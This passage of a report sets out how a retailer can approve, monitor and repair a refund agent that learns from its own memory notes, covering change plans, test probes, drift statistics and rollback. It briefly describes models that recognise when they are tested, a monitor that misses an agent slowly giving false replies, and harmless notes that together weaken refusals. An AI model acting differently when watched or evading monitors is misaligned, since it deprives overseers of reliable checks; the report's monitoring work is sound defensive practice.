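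| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | New rules on delivery charges for damaged goods, within the current refund limit |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce the changes | A set of test tickets, with a rule that every amount must be right before the note is used |
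| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol deals with the risks | Fewer corrections, but a risk that the agent also refunds delivery on goods that customers simply didn't want |

The FDA's approach is a better model for workplace agents than a general statement that the system learns, because it links each kind of change to a test. But it depends on testing each change before it takes effect. The refund agent can write a note in the morning and use it in the afternoon, so the retailer can adopt this approach only if its software can hold a note back until somebody has tested it.

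In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank supervisors told banks to validate material changes to their models, monitor the models in use and review each one at least once a year. They had conventional models in mind, such as those that estimate losses on loans. A yearly review suits a model that changes only when somebody decides to change it, but by its first yearly review the refund agent would have handled about 12,000 tickets and might have changed its own behaviour many times.

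AI developers also reassess their products, but mostly for other reasons. The safety policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI mainly cover severe harms that a model could make possible, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers would therefore naturally reassess when a model becomes more capable, rather than when a retailer's notes on refunds change. New information can also change an assessment, as it did when Anthropic gave a less reassuring risk rating in September. An employer should take such revisions into account, but it can't expect the developer to notice that the employer's agent has learned a bad rule.

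### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

The most direct guidance for employers comes from the World Economic Forum. It proposes that an organisation write an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each workflow in which it uses an agent. The profile has seven parts:

- the agent's identity and the limits of its job
- the workflow, systems and kinds of data involved
- what the agent may do, and which actions need a check
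- how the software enforces those limits
- the evidence required for release and for any wider authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- approvals, dates for review and reasons for a new authorisation

The profile requires a new authorisation when the agent's scope, setting, tools, authority or risk level changes, and after incidents or drift. It doesn't require one when the agent's memory grows. A harmful effect of memory would count as drift, but only after somebody had detected it. If the refund agent learned in March to accept refund requests without receipts, the profile would require no review until the wrong refunds appeared in the monitoring.

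At the design stage, the organisation has to describe what information the agent keeps between sessions, for how long, and how this affects its autonomy. The World Economic Forum also wants test evidence tied to a specific configuration of the system, which fits the argument that test results apply only to the state the agent was in when tested. But the record made at release consists of the version, the configuration and the agent's authority, and does not explicitly include a memory snapshot. In January the retailer could have recorded the agent's memory as "empty". If it approves the agent again in June, it will need a copy of the agent's notes to know what it approved.

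The guide also recommends that people review updates instead of letting software apply them automatically. This recommendation covers planned improvements to an agent, such as new instructions or a different model. Extending it to notes would be safe but slow, because agents couldn't use anything they had learned until somebody had read it. The retailer could instead require a review only for notes that can affect important decisions.

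The guide is based on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and it includes no results from organisations that have used the profile. It is best treated as a thorough checklist, and an employer whose agent learns should add the agent's memory as an item.

### A change plan for the refund agent

The retailer can apply the FDA's idea of planning changes in advance by including a change plan in the agent's approval. The plan below assumes that the agent proposes refunds of up to £50 and an employee checks each one.

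| Change | What the plan requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A note on tone, layout or where to find an order | Nothing beforehand | It doesn't set an amount or decide who is entitled to a refund |
| A new rule on amounts or proof, such as delivery charges or missing receipts | A test before use | One rule can affect hundreds of refunds |
| A summary or clean-up that rewrites many notes at once | A test before use | It can delete a warning or drop a condition |
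| A change by the vendor to how the memory is stored, searched or shared | A test before use | Different notes may reach the same ticket |
| A new kind of ticket, such as orders from the old archive | New approval | The original approval didn't cover these decisions |
| A higher refund limit, or payment without an employee's check | New approval | Errors become larger, or fewer people catch them |
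| A new tool, including a script that the agent wrote | New approval | One mistake can affect many customers at once |
| A memory shared with another team or agent | New approval | Rules and personal details reach people nobody considered |
| A new base model | New approval | All the earlier results came from the old model |

A test shows whether the agent still does its approved job well enough. If the agent fails, the note stays out of use. A new approval is a decision to give the agent a different job, a different model or less supervision. The person who makes that decision should be accountable for the losses if it goes wrong.

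A new approval can reuse some earlier test results. Schnurr points to the EU's general guide on product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If the retailer raises the refund limit, it needs to check how the agent handles large refunds and fraud, but it can keep its results on whether the agent writes politely. A new base model could affect everything, so very few of the old results would still apply.

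The agent shouldn't decide by itself which of its notes need a test, because it could misjudge a note as easily as a ticket. Software could hold back every note that mentions an amount, a deadline, proof of purchase or a right to a refund. Suppose the agent writes 600 notes a month and the software holds back 30. If a manager spends ten minutes on each, the work takes five hours a month, a tenth of the time employees spent checking refunds in January.

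Some notes will get past this filter. "Treat crushed packaging as damage" doesn't mention money, but it would make the agent add a delivery charge to more refunds. The retailer can reduce the problem by keeping the approved refund rules in a separate list that the agent can read but not edit, and by having ordinary software calculate the amount. The agent then decides only what kind of case it has. It could still choose the wrong kind because of a bad note, but it couldn't invent a new rate.

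The plan also has to cover changes in what the agent does, whatever its notes contain. According to the table, March's tip about the archive needs no test because it only explained where to find an order. But the tip led the agent to start deciding a new kind of ticket. The retailer should count how many tickets of each kind the agent decides. When the count for any kind rises from zero, those tickets should go back to employees until somebody has approved the change.

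Small changes can also add up. In earlier experiments, notes on ordinary procedures weakened agents' refusals even though each note was harmless. The retailer should limit how many unchecked notes the agent can collect, or for how long, before somebody tests them together. If the agent reaches the limit before anyone has time to run the test, it can go back to the last memory snapshot that passed.

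Under this plan, the retailer could have handled February's delivery rule in an afternoon. The software would have held back the new note because it mentions a charge. A manager would have tested the note on tickets for damaged goods and for goods customers no longer wanted, and released it if the agent added delivery only to the damaged ones. Before the longer return period starts in May, the retailer should update the instructions, remove any notes that still give 30 days, and test the agent on a return made on day 45.

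## Reviewing an agent after approval

The change plan covers changes that the retailer can anticipate, such as a new note about money. To find the others, the retailer has to review the agent by comparing what it does now with what it did at approval and with what the refund policy currently requires.

There is no settled way to review an agent after approval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) learned from three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, reliability of service, interactions with people, security, compliance, and effects on society. A bad refund rule falls into the first category, where practitioners lacked agreed thresholds for action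 and good sets of correct answers to test against. How often to re-evaluate a system, and what should trigger a re-evaluation, were still open questions.

The retailer therefore has to put together its own system. The one below has six steps, with rough costs for 1,000 tickets a month.

| Step | What it finds or fixes | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the agent state | Which part changed, and when | Whether the change matters | A few days to set up |
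| Rerun fixed probes | Changed answers on known kinds of ticket | Kinds of ticket without a probe | 50 hours to write 300 probes, then two hours a month |
| Recheck live tickets | New problems in real work | Problems with rare tickets | 2.5 hours a week |
| Read and prune the notes | False or outdated rules | Harmless notes that do damage together | About a minute a note |
| Investigate | The note or stage behind an error | Causes outside the agent's records | Hours or days per case |
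| Restore an earlier snapshot | Known bad notes | Copies elsewhere, and refunds already paid | Everything useful learned since |

### Recording the agent state

Every night, software saves the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and a copy of the memory. The log for each ticket shows which notes the agent retrieved. Five thousand notes of 300 characters take up about 1.5 megabytes, so a year of nightly copies fits into less than a gigabyte. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because if the retailer deletes Ann Taylor's details from the memory, it also has to delete them from the copies.

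Before buying an agent, an employer should check whether it can export the agent's memory and load an old copy. Viewing and deleting single notes, as Asana's product allows, helps with corrections but doesn't restore a note the agent has overwritten.

### Rerunning the probes

Once a month, software runs the agent on the same 300 test tickets twice, once with the latest memory snapshot in read-only mode and once without memory. Each ticket has a known correct amount, so ordinary software can score the answers without the false alarms of an AI judge.

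The run without memory helps identify the cause of a change. If the agent's answers have changed only when it has its notes, the notes are the likely cause. If they have also changed without the notes, something else is different. For example, the vendor may have updated the model without telling customers.

The retailer has to decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met another definition of fairness, and the two sides never disagreed about the data. A refund team could have a similar argument over whether an overpayment of £4.50 is a serious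 error.

Some models can tell when they are being tested, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, so the probes should look like ordinary tickets. The refund team should also keep about 60 of the probes secret. Otherwise, people will edit the notes until the agent passes the probes, and the score will stop reflecting how well the agent does its other work.

Running each probe five times with memory and five times without takes 3,000 runs a month. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 with plain history cost about 6 cents a task. At that rate, the monthly test would cost about $180. Most of the human work is writing the probes, which takes perhaps ten minutes each, and reading the answers that changed.

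### How many cases are enough

If the agent passes all n probes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.

| Probes, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

This applies only to tickets like the ones in the test. If the retailer picked 300 past tickets at random, about nine would be gift returns, and the agent could pass all nine and still get more than a quarter of gift returns wrong. The retailer should deliberately include 60 gift returns. The other 240 probes can still lower the limit for ordinary tickets to about 1.2 per cent.

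Finding a change takes more cases than setting a limit. Suppose the retailer checks one random sample of tickets in January and another in June, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the error rate has risen from 1 to 3 per cent. With a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of tickets it needs at each date is

n = [1.645 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97)]² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 605

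The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of success. The 0.02 in the first square root is the average of the two rates, and the 0.02 in the divisor is the difference between them.

Fixed probes need far fewer cases because the tickets are the same at both dates. If five probes that the agent used to pass now fail, and none has changed in the other direction, chance is an unlikely explanation. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would be failures only about 3 per cent of the time. The agent's answers have to be fairly stable for this comparison to work, so each probe gets five runs and the majority answer counts. The result shows only that the agent has changed on these probes, not how many live tickets it gets wrong.

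### Rechecking live tickets

Each week, the retailer picks 50 finished tickets at random, and a second employee works out the right outcome for each without seeing what the agent proposed or the first employee approved. Seeing £44.50 on the form would make the second employee more likely to think that amount is right. The sample has to include tickets that ended without a refund, because customers the agent wrongly turned away never appear on a refund form.

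Live tickets show problems that nobody thought to write a probe for, such as those caused by a new product line or a new kind of fraud. They are much less useful for rare cases. In the earlier example, the agent's error rate on gift returns rose from 5 to 30 per cent. A weekly sample of 50 contains one or two gift returns, so the change adds less than one error every two weeks. Among the 60 gift probes, failures would rise from about three to 18, and the retailer would see the increase the next time it ran them.

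Complaints are another source, and they cost nothing to collect. But they arrive late, and customers who received too much money rarely complain.

### Looking every week

A retailer that tests for a change every week at the 5 per cent level has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), assuming the tests are independent and nothing changes. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compares five common methods of detecting drift and warns that even a low rate of false alarms adds up under continuous monitoring, until people stop paying attention to the alarms.

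The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Singh found that it reduced false alarms but often missed more real changes. For the retailer, it would set the significance level for each weekly test at about 0.1 per cent. The retailer would then need about 1,520 tickets at each date, instead of 605, to detect the same rise, but it handles only about 230 a week.

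A cumulative-sum chart uses the tickets better, because it adds up small signs over several weeks. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the calculation as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + Z_t − μ₀ − δ)

Here Z_t is the number of errors in this week's sample, μ₀ is the normal number, and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S_t never falls below zero, so a good month doesn't offset a bad one that follows. Suppose a sample of 50 normally contains one error, the allowance is one, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches four.

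| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The agent has had too many weeks in a row with three or more errors in the sample. No single week looks alarming, since a sample has that many errors by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The next table compares this chart with simpler rules applied to one week at a time. The times are averages.

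| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Time to notice a rise from 2% to 4% | Time to notice a rise from 2% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more errors in one week | 1 year | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Five or more errors in one week | 6 years | 20 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Running total reaches four | 12 years | 14 weeks | 4 weeks |

The chart gives half as many false alarms as the second rule and is quicker. The first rule is even quicker, and a retailer that can tolerate a false alarm every year might reasonably prefer it.

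Either way, the retailer has to set the threshold from its own tickets. *KAISEN* (2026) tested cumulative-sum charts on clinical risk models in three simulated patient cohorts. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises deciding on an acceptable false-alarm rate before choosing one.

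### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Some tests, which statisticians call anytime-valid, let a reviewer check the results after every ticket and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. The reviewer can think of such a test as a bet against the claim that the agent is fine.

Suppose the claim is that the agent makes serious errors on at most 1 per cent of tickets, and the reviewer suspects the rate is 3 per cent. The reviewer starts with an imaginary £1. Each error multiplies the money by 3 (0.03 ÷ 0.01), and each correct ticket multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97 ÷ 0.99). If the claim is true, the reviewer makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the money reaches £20, the reviewer can reject the claim at the 5 per cent level, however often she has checked the total. Four errors in the first 70 tickets would be enough, because they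 turn £1 into about £21. If the true rate is 3 per cent, reaching £20 takes about 250 tickets on average.

This freedom reduces the chance of detecting a real effect. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with 100 observations, in which an ordinary test at the end detects a moderate effect 91 per cent of the time. A standard sequential test detects it only 79 per cent of the time, even though it is given the size of the effect in advance. The ordinary test is therefore better for a retailer that looks only once a year.

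Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used this kind of bet on language models in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They removed the safety training from ten copies each of safety-trained Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models. Each copy and its original received the same prompts, software scored how toxic the replies were, and the test bet on the difference. With up to 2,000 prompts per trial, the test detected the least altered copies of Llama in almost 80 per cent of trials. It needed fewer prompts to detect heavily altered copies. When the researchers compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent.

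That experiment changed the weights, not a memory, but the test only needs scored replies, so it should also work for comparing two memory snapshots of the same agent. The test also has a setting for how much change to tolerate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a benign change shouldn't set off an expensive response, so this setting matters for an agent that is supposed to learn. But the tolerance only accounts for the size of a change, so a large improvement would still set off the alarm.

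Reviewers also like to choose cases based on their suspicions, which ordinary statistical tests don't allow for. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test that stays valid when the auditor chooses each case based on earlier ones. In one experiment, the test showed that a system for extracting patients' social circumstances from clinical notes was not robust. With such a test, an employee who notices one odd gift return could then review only gift returns. She would learn whether the agent has a weakness there, but not its error rate on all tickets.

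### When the reference itself moves

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of alarm rules on long conversations. A cumulative-sum rule the researchers developed on one model detected only six of 18 declining conversations with a second model and one of 18 with a third. Another rule detected 11 of 18 with the second model and 16 of 18 with the third, but it also went off in six and three, respectively, of the 12 conversations meant to be stable. The paper attributes these results to the lack of a normal period for comparison, since quality began to fall with the first turn.

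Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a related problem with agents that learn. Five simulated agents asked one another 50 questions and saved the answers. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. A chart with a fixed reference from an early period kept raising alarms because the agents were learning the new answers. A chart with a moving reference based on the last 200 steps stopped raising those alarms. But when one agent gradually began to give false replies over 800 steps, the moving reference shifted with it and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed low.

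Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor has this tradeoff between flagging honest learning and missing slow sabotage. But their charts measure how similar the agents' answers are, not whether they are right. If the retailer counts errors against its current refund policy, learning the correct delivery rule lowers the count, and a slow decline in the agent's answers can't shift the standard they are checked against. This requires someone to know the right answer to every ticket in the sample and to update the probes whenever the policy changes.

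### Reading the notes

Reading all 5,000 notes at a minute each would take 83 hours. A random sample is quicker, but if a manager reads 300 notes and finds nothing wrong, up to 1 per cent of all the notes, or 50, could still be bad. She should start with the notes that the agent retrieves most often, which she can find in the log, and then read the new ones.

The manager should delete notes that are false, out of date or duplicated. She should not delete a note just because the agent rarely uses it, since it may be an important warning. After the clean-up, she should run the probes again.

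Reading can't reveal notes that are harmless one by one but weaken an agent's refusals together. Only a test of the whole memory can.

### Controls on the memory

Four controls reduce the number of bad notes a reviewer has to find. The evidence for them is uneven.

**Source labels** record where a note came from and whom it concerns. They have the best results so far. Naming the owner nearly eliminated the use of strangers' logins, though agents finished slightly fewer tasks. Labels also make investigation faster. In Asana's product, a user who finds a wrong rule can follow its link to the source document and correct both the document and the note.

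**Expiry dates** remove notes that are probably out of date. The closest tests are of memories that favour recent items. In AgingBench, one such memory stayed up to date but lost nearly all the fixed facts. Helm and colleagues only gave newer notes more weight in search and let them replace old answers. Their agents remained almost perfect on fixed questions and did much better on changing ones than agents that kept the first answer they learned. So giving every note the same expiry date is a poor idea. A note on a late courier could expire after two weeks and a note on a customer's dispute a month after the ticket closes, but an approved refund rule should stay until somebody changes the policy.

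**Approval of new rules** is part of the retailer's change plan, but nobody seems to have measured how many bad rules an approver would catch. The retailer can test this by slipping ten bad rules into the manager's queue. If she rejects all ten, her true catch rate is probably at least 74 per cent (0.05 to the power of 1/10). Approval also delays useful rules, since they have no effect until she has reviewed them.

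**Separate memories** for each team or customer are the most reliable way to stop leaks, if the separation works. The retailer should test it with made-up records, for example by adding a fictional customer to one team's memory and asking about that customer from another team's account. The approved refund rules must still be stored where every team can read them.

### Finding the cause and going back

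The first response to an alarm should be to limit the damage. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses, from human review to suspending one feature. If the agent is mishandling gift returns, employees can take them over while the agent continues its other work.

The next task is to find out which stage failed. Zhu and colleagues do this by replacing one part of the memory at a time with an ideal version. The retailer could do the same with its 60 gift probes, using the saved snapshot:

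| What the agent receives | Correct answers out of 60 | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 57 | The memory is causing the errors |
| Its own memory, as usual | 42 | |
| The right notes from its memory, picked by hand | 43 | The search is not the main problem |
| The original tickets instead of its notes | 56 | The agent wrote bad notes |

If the score had jumped in the third row, the search would have caused the failure. If it had stayed low even in the last row, the model would have had the right information and misused it. Knowing which stage failed saves money because a stronger model fixes only the stages it performs itself, as Zhu and colleagues found. For example, buying a better model to answer tickets won't restore a condition that an earlier summary left out.

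To find the bad note, the retailer can take the notes that were included in the failed tickets, remove half of them and run the probes again, then keep halving the group that contains the bad note. With 16 notes, four rounds are enough. This doesn't work if the failures occur only when several notes are combined, in which case the retailer has to test groups of notes.

A company that finds a bad note can either delete it or restore the last snapshot that passed review. Deleting the note keeps everything else the agent has learned, but summaries and scripts based on the note may survive. Restoring the snapshot removes those too, along with up to a month of good notes. At 600 notes a month, deleting is better if the log shows what the agent derived from the bad note. Otherwise, restoring is safer. Neither option reverses a wrong refund or removes a rule that another agent has copied, so somebody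 also has to review the tickets where the agent used the note.

There is little research on whether such repairs last. In a survey drawing on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on keeping bad information out, but very little on repairing records derived from it or on retesting an agent after it resumes learning. They point out that proving a repair works is harder than proving an attack works, because a repair has to close every route by which the bad note could come back and an attacker needs only one.

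The agent may also relearn the same rule from employees who keep approving delivery refunds on unwanted goods. The retailer should therefore fix the feedback, run the failed probes on the day of the repair, and run them again after the agent has handled another few hundred tickets. It also has to reset the running total to zero. Xie adds that guarantees from before a real change may no longer hold and may have to be rebuilt, which for the retailer means measuring the normal error rate again.

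### Freezing, resetting or restricting the agent

An employer can reduce this work by freezing the agent's memory after approval, so that the agent reads its notes but can't add any. Test results then stay valid as long as the work and the rest of the agent's state stay the same. But a frozen agent falls behind when facts change. In a study by Helm and colleagues, agents that kept their first answers soon got only about 20 per cent of the questions with changing answers right, no better than chance.

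As a compromise, the retailer can freeze the agent's memory for a month at a time. It holds new notes until the first of each month, then tests them together and releases them. The agent could therefore keep leaving out the delivery charge for a month before the new rule takes effect. If 200 of the month's 1,000 tickets concern damaged goods, employees would have to correct about 150 more of them than if the rule were in use. The extra corrections are tedious but harmless, and a monthly freeze is probably the best arrangement for work where errors are serious.

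Regular resets, such as emptying the memory every month, are easier to run and would limit the build-up of personal details and half-relevant notes. They are harder to recommend because the agent would repeat its early mistakes after each reset, and employees would have to teach it the same lessons again. A reset makes more sense if the approved rules are kept in a separate list that isn't erased.

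Tighter permissions can also replace some of the review. Suppose the agent may pay refunds of up to £10 without a check, and there are 300 of these a month. Even if it got 6 per cent of them wrong, the retailer would lose at most £180 a month. The weekly rechecks take nearly 11 hours a month and cost about as much, so they would hardly be worth doing for these refunds alone. The probes for leaks should continue, because this comparison covers only money.

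A mixture seems best for the retailer's agent. New notes follow the change plan, notes about customers expire, and the payment limit stays low until the reviews have been good for some time.

### A year of reviews for the refund agent

The World Economic Forum recommends that one person supervise an agent live and another accept the risk. The refund team's leader supervises the agent and may pause it at any time. Only the head of customer service, who is accountable for the losses, may restart it or expand its job. The leader must pause the agent's work on the affected kind of ticket if the running total reaches four, if five probes newly fail and none newly passes, or if the agent reveals one customer's details to another.

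| When | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January, before launch | The team writes 300 probes, tests the agent with an empty memory and saves the first snapshot | 50 |
| Every night | Software saves the agent state | 0 |
| Every week | A second employee reworks 50 random tickets, and the leader updates the running total | 2.5 |
| Every month | Software runs the probes with and without memory; the leader reads changed answers, and a manager tests the notes that the software held back | 7 |
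| March, June, September and December | The manager reads the most-used notes and deletes outdated ones; the team replaces 30 probes, plants ten known errors in the ordinary checks, and practises restoring a snapshot on a test copy | 12 each time |
| May, before the return period changes | The team updates the instructions and the correct answers to the probes, removes notes that mention 30 days, and tests a return made on day 45 | 8 |
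| November, before the Christmas rush | The team adds probes on gift returns and disputed charges, and agrees who will do the weekly rechecks in the busiest weeks | 4 |
| The following January | The head of customer service reviews the year's results and renews the approval, narrows the job or retires the agent | 40 |

This adds up to about 360 hours a year, on top of the 600 that employees spend on ordinary checks. That is a lot for an agent that proposes small refunds when people already check every one, and the retailer could reasonably halve the weekly sample and accept slower alarms.

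If the agent takes on 5,000 tickets a month, checking every refund would take 3,000 hours a year. The samples and probes can stay the same size, because their precision depends on how many cases the retailer tests, not on how many tickets the agent handles. Only the notes waiting for approval would increase, which would bring the review to about 600 hours. If the retailer retires the agent instead, it has to withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and hand the open tickets to employees. It should also decide which notes to keep, since some refund rules may exist nowhere else.
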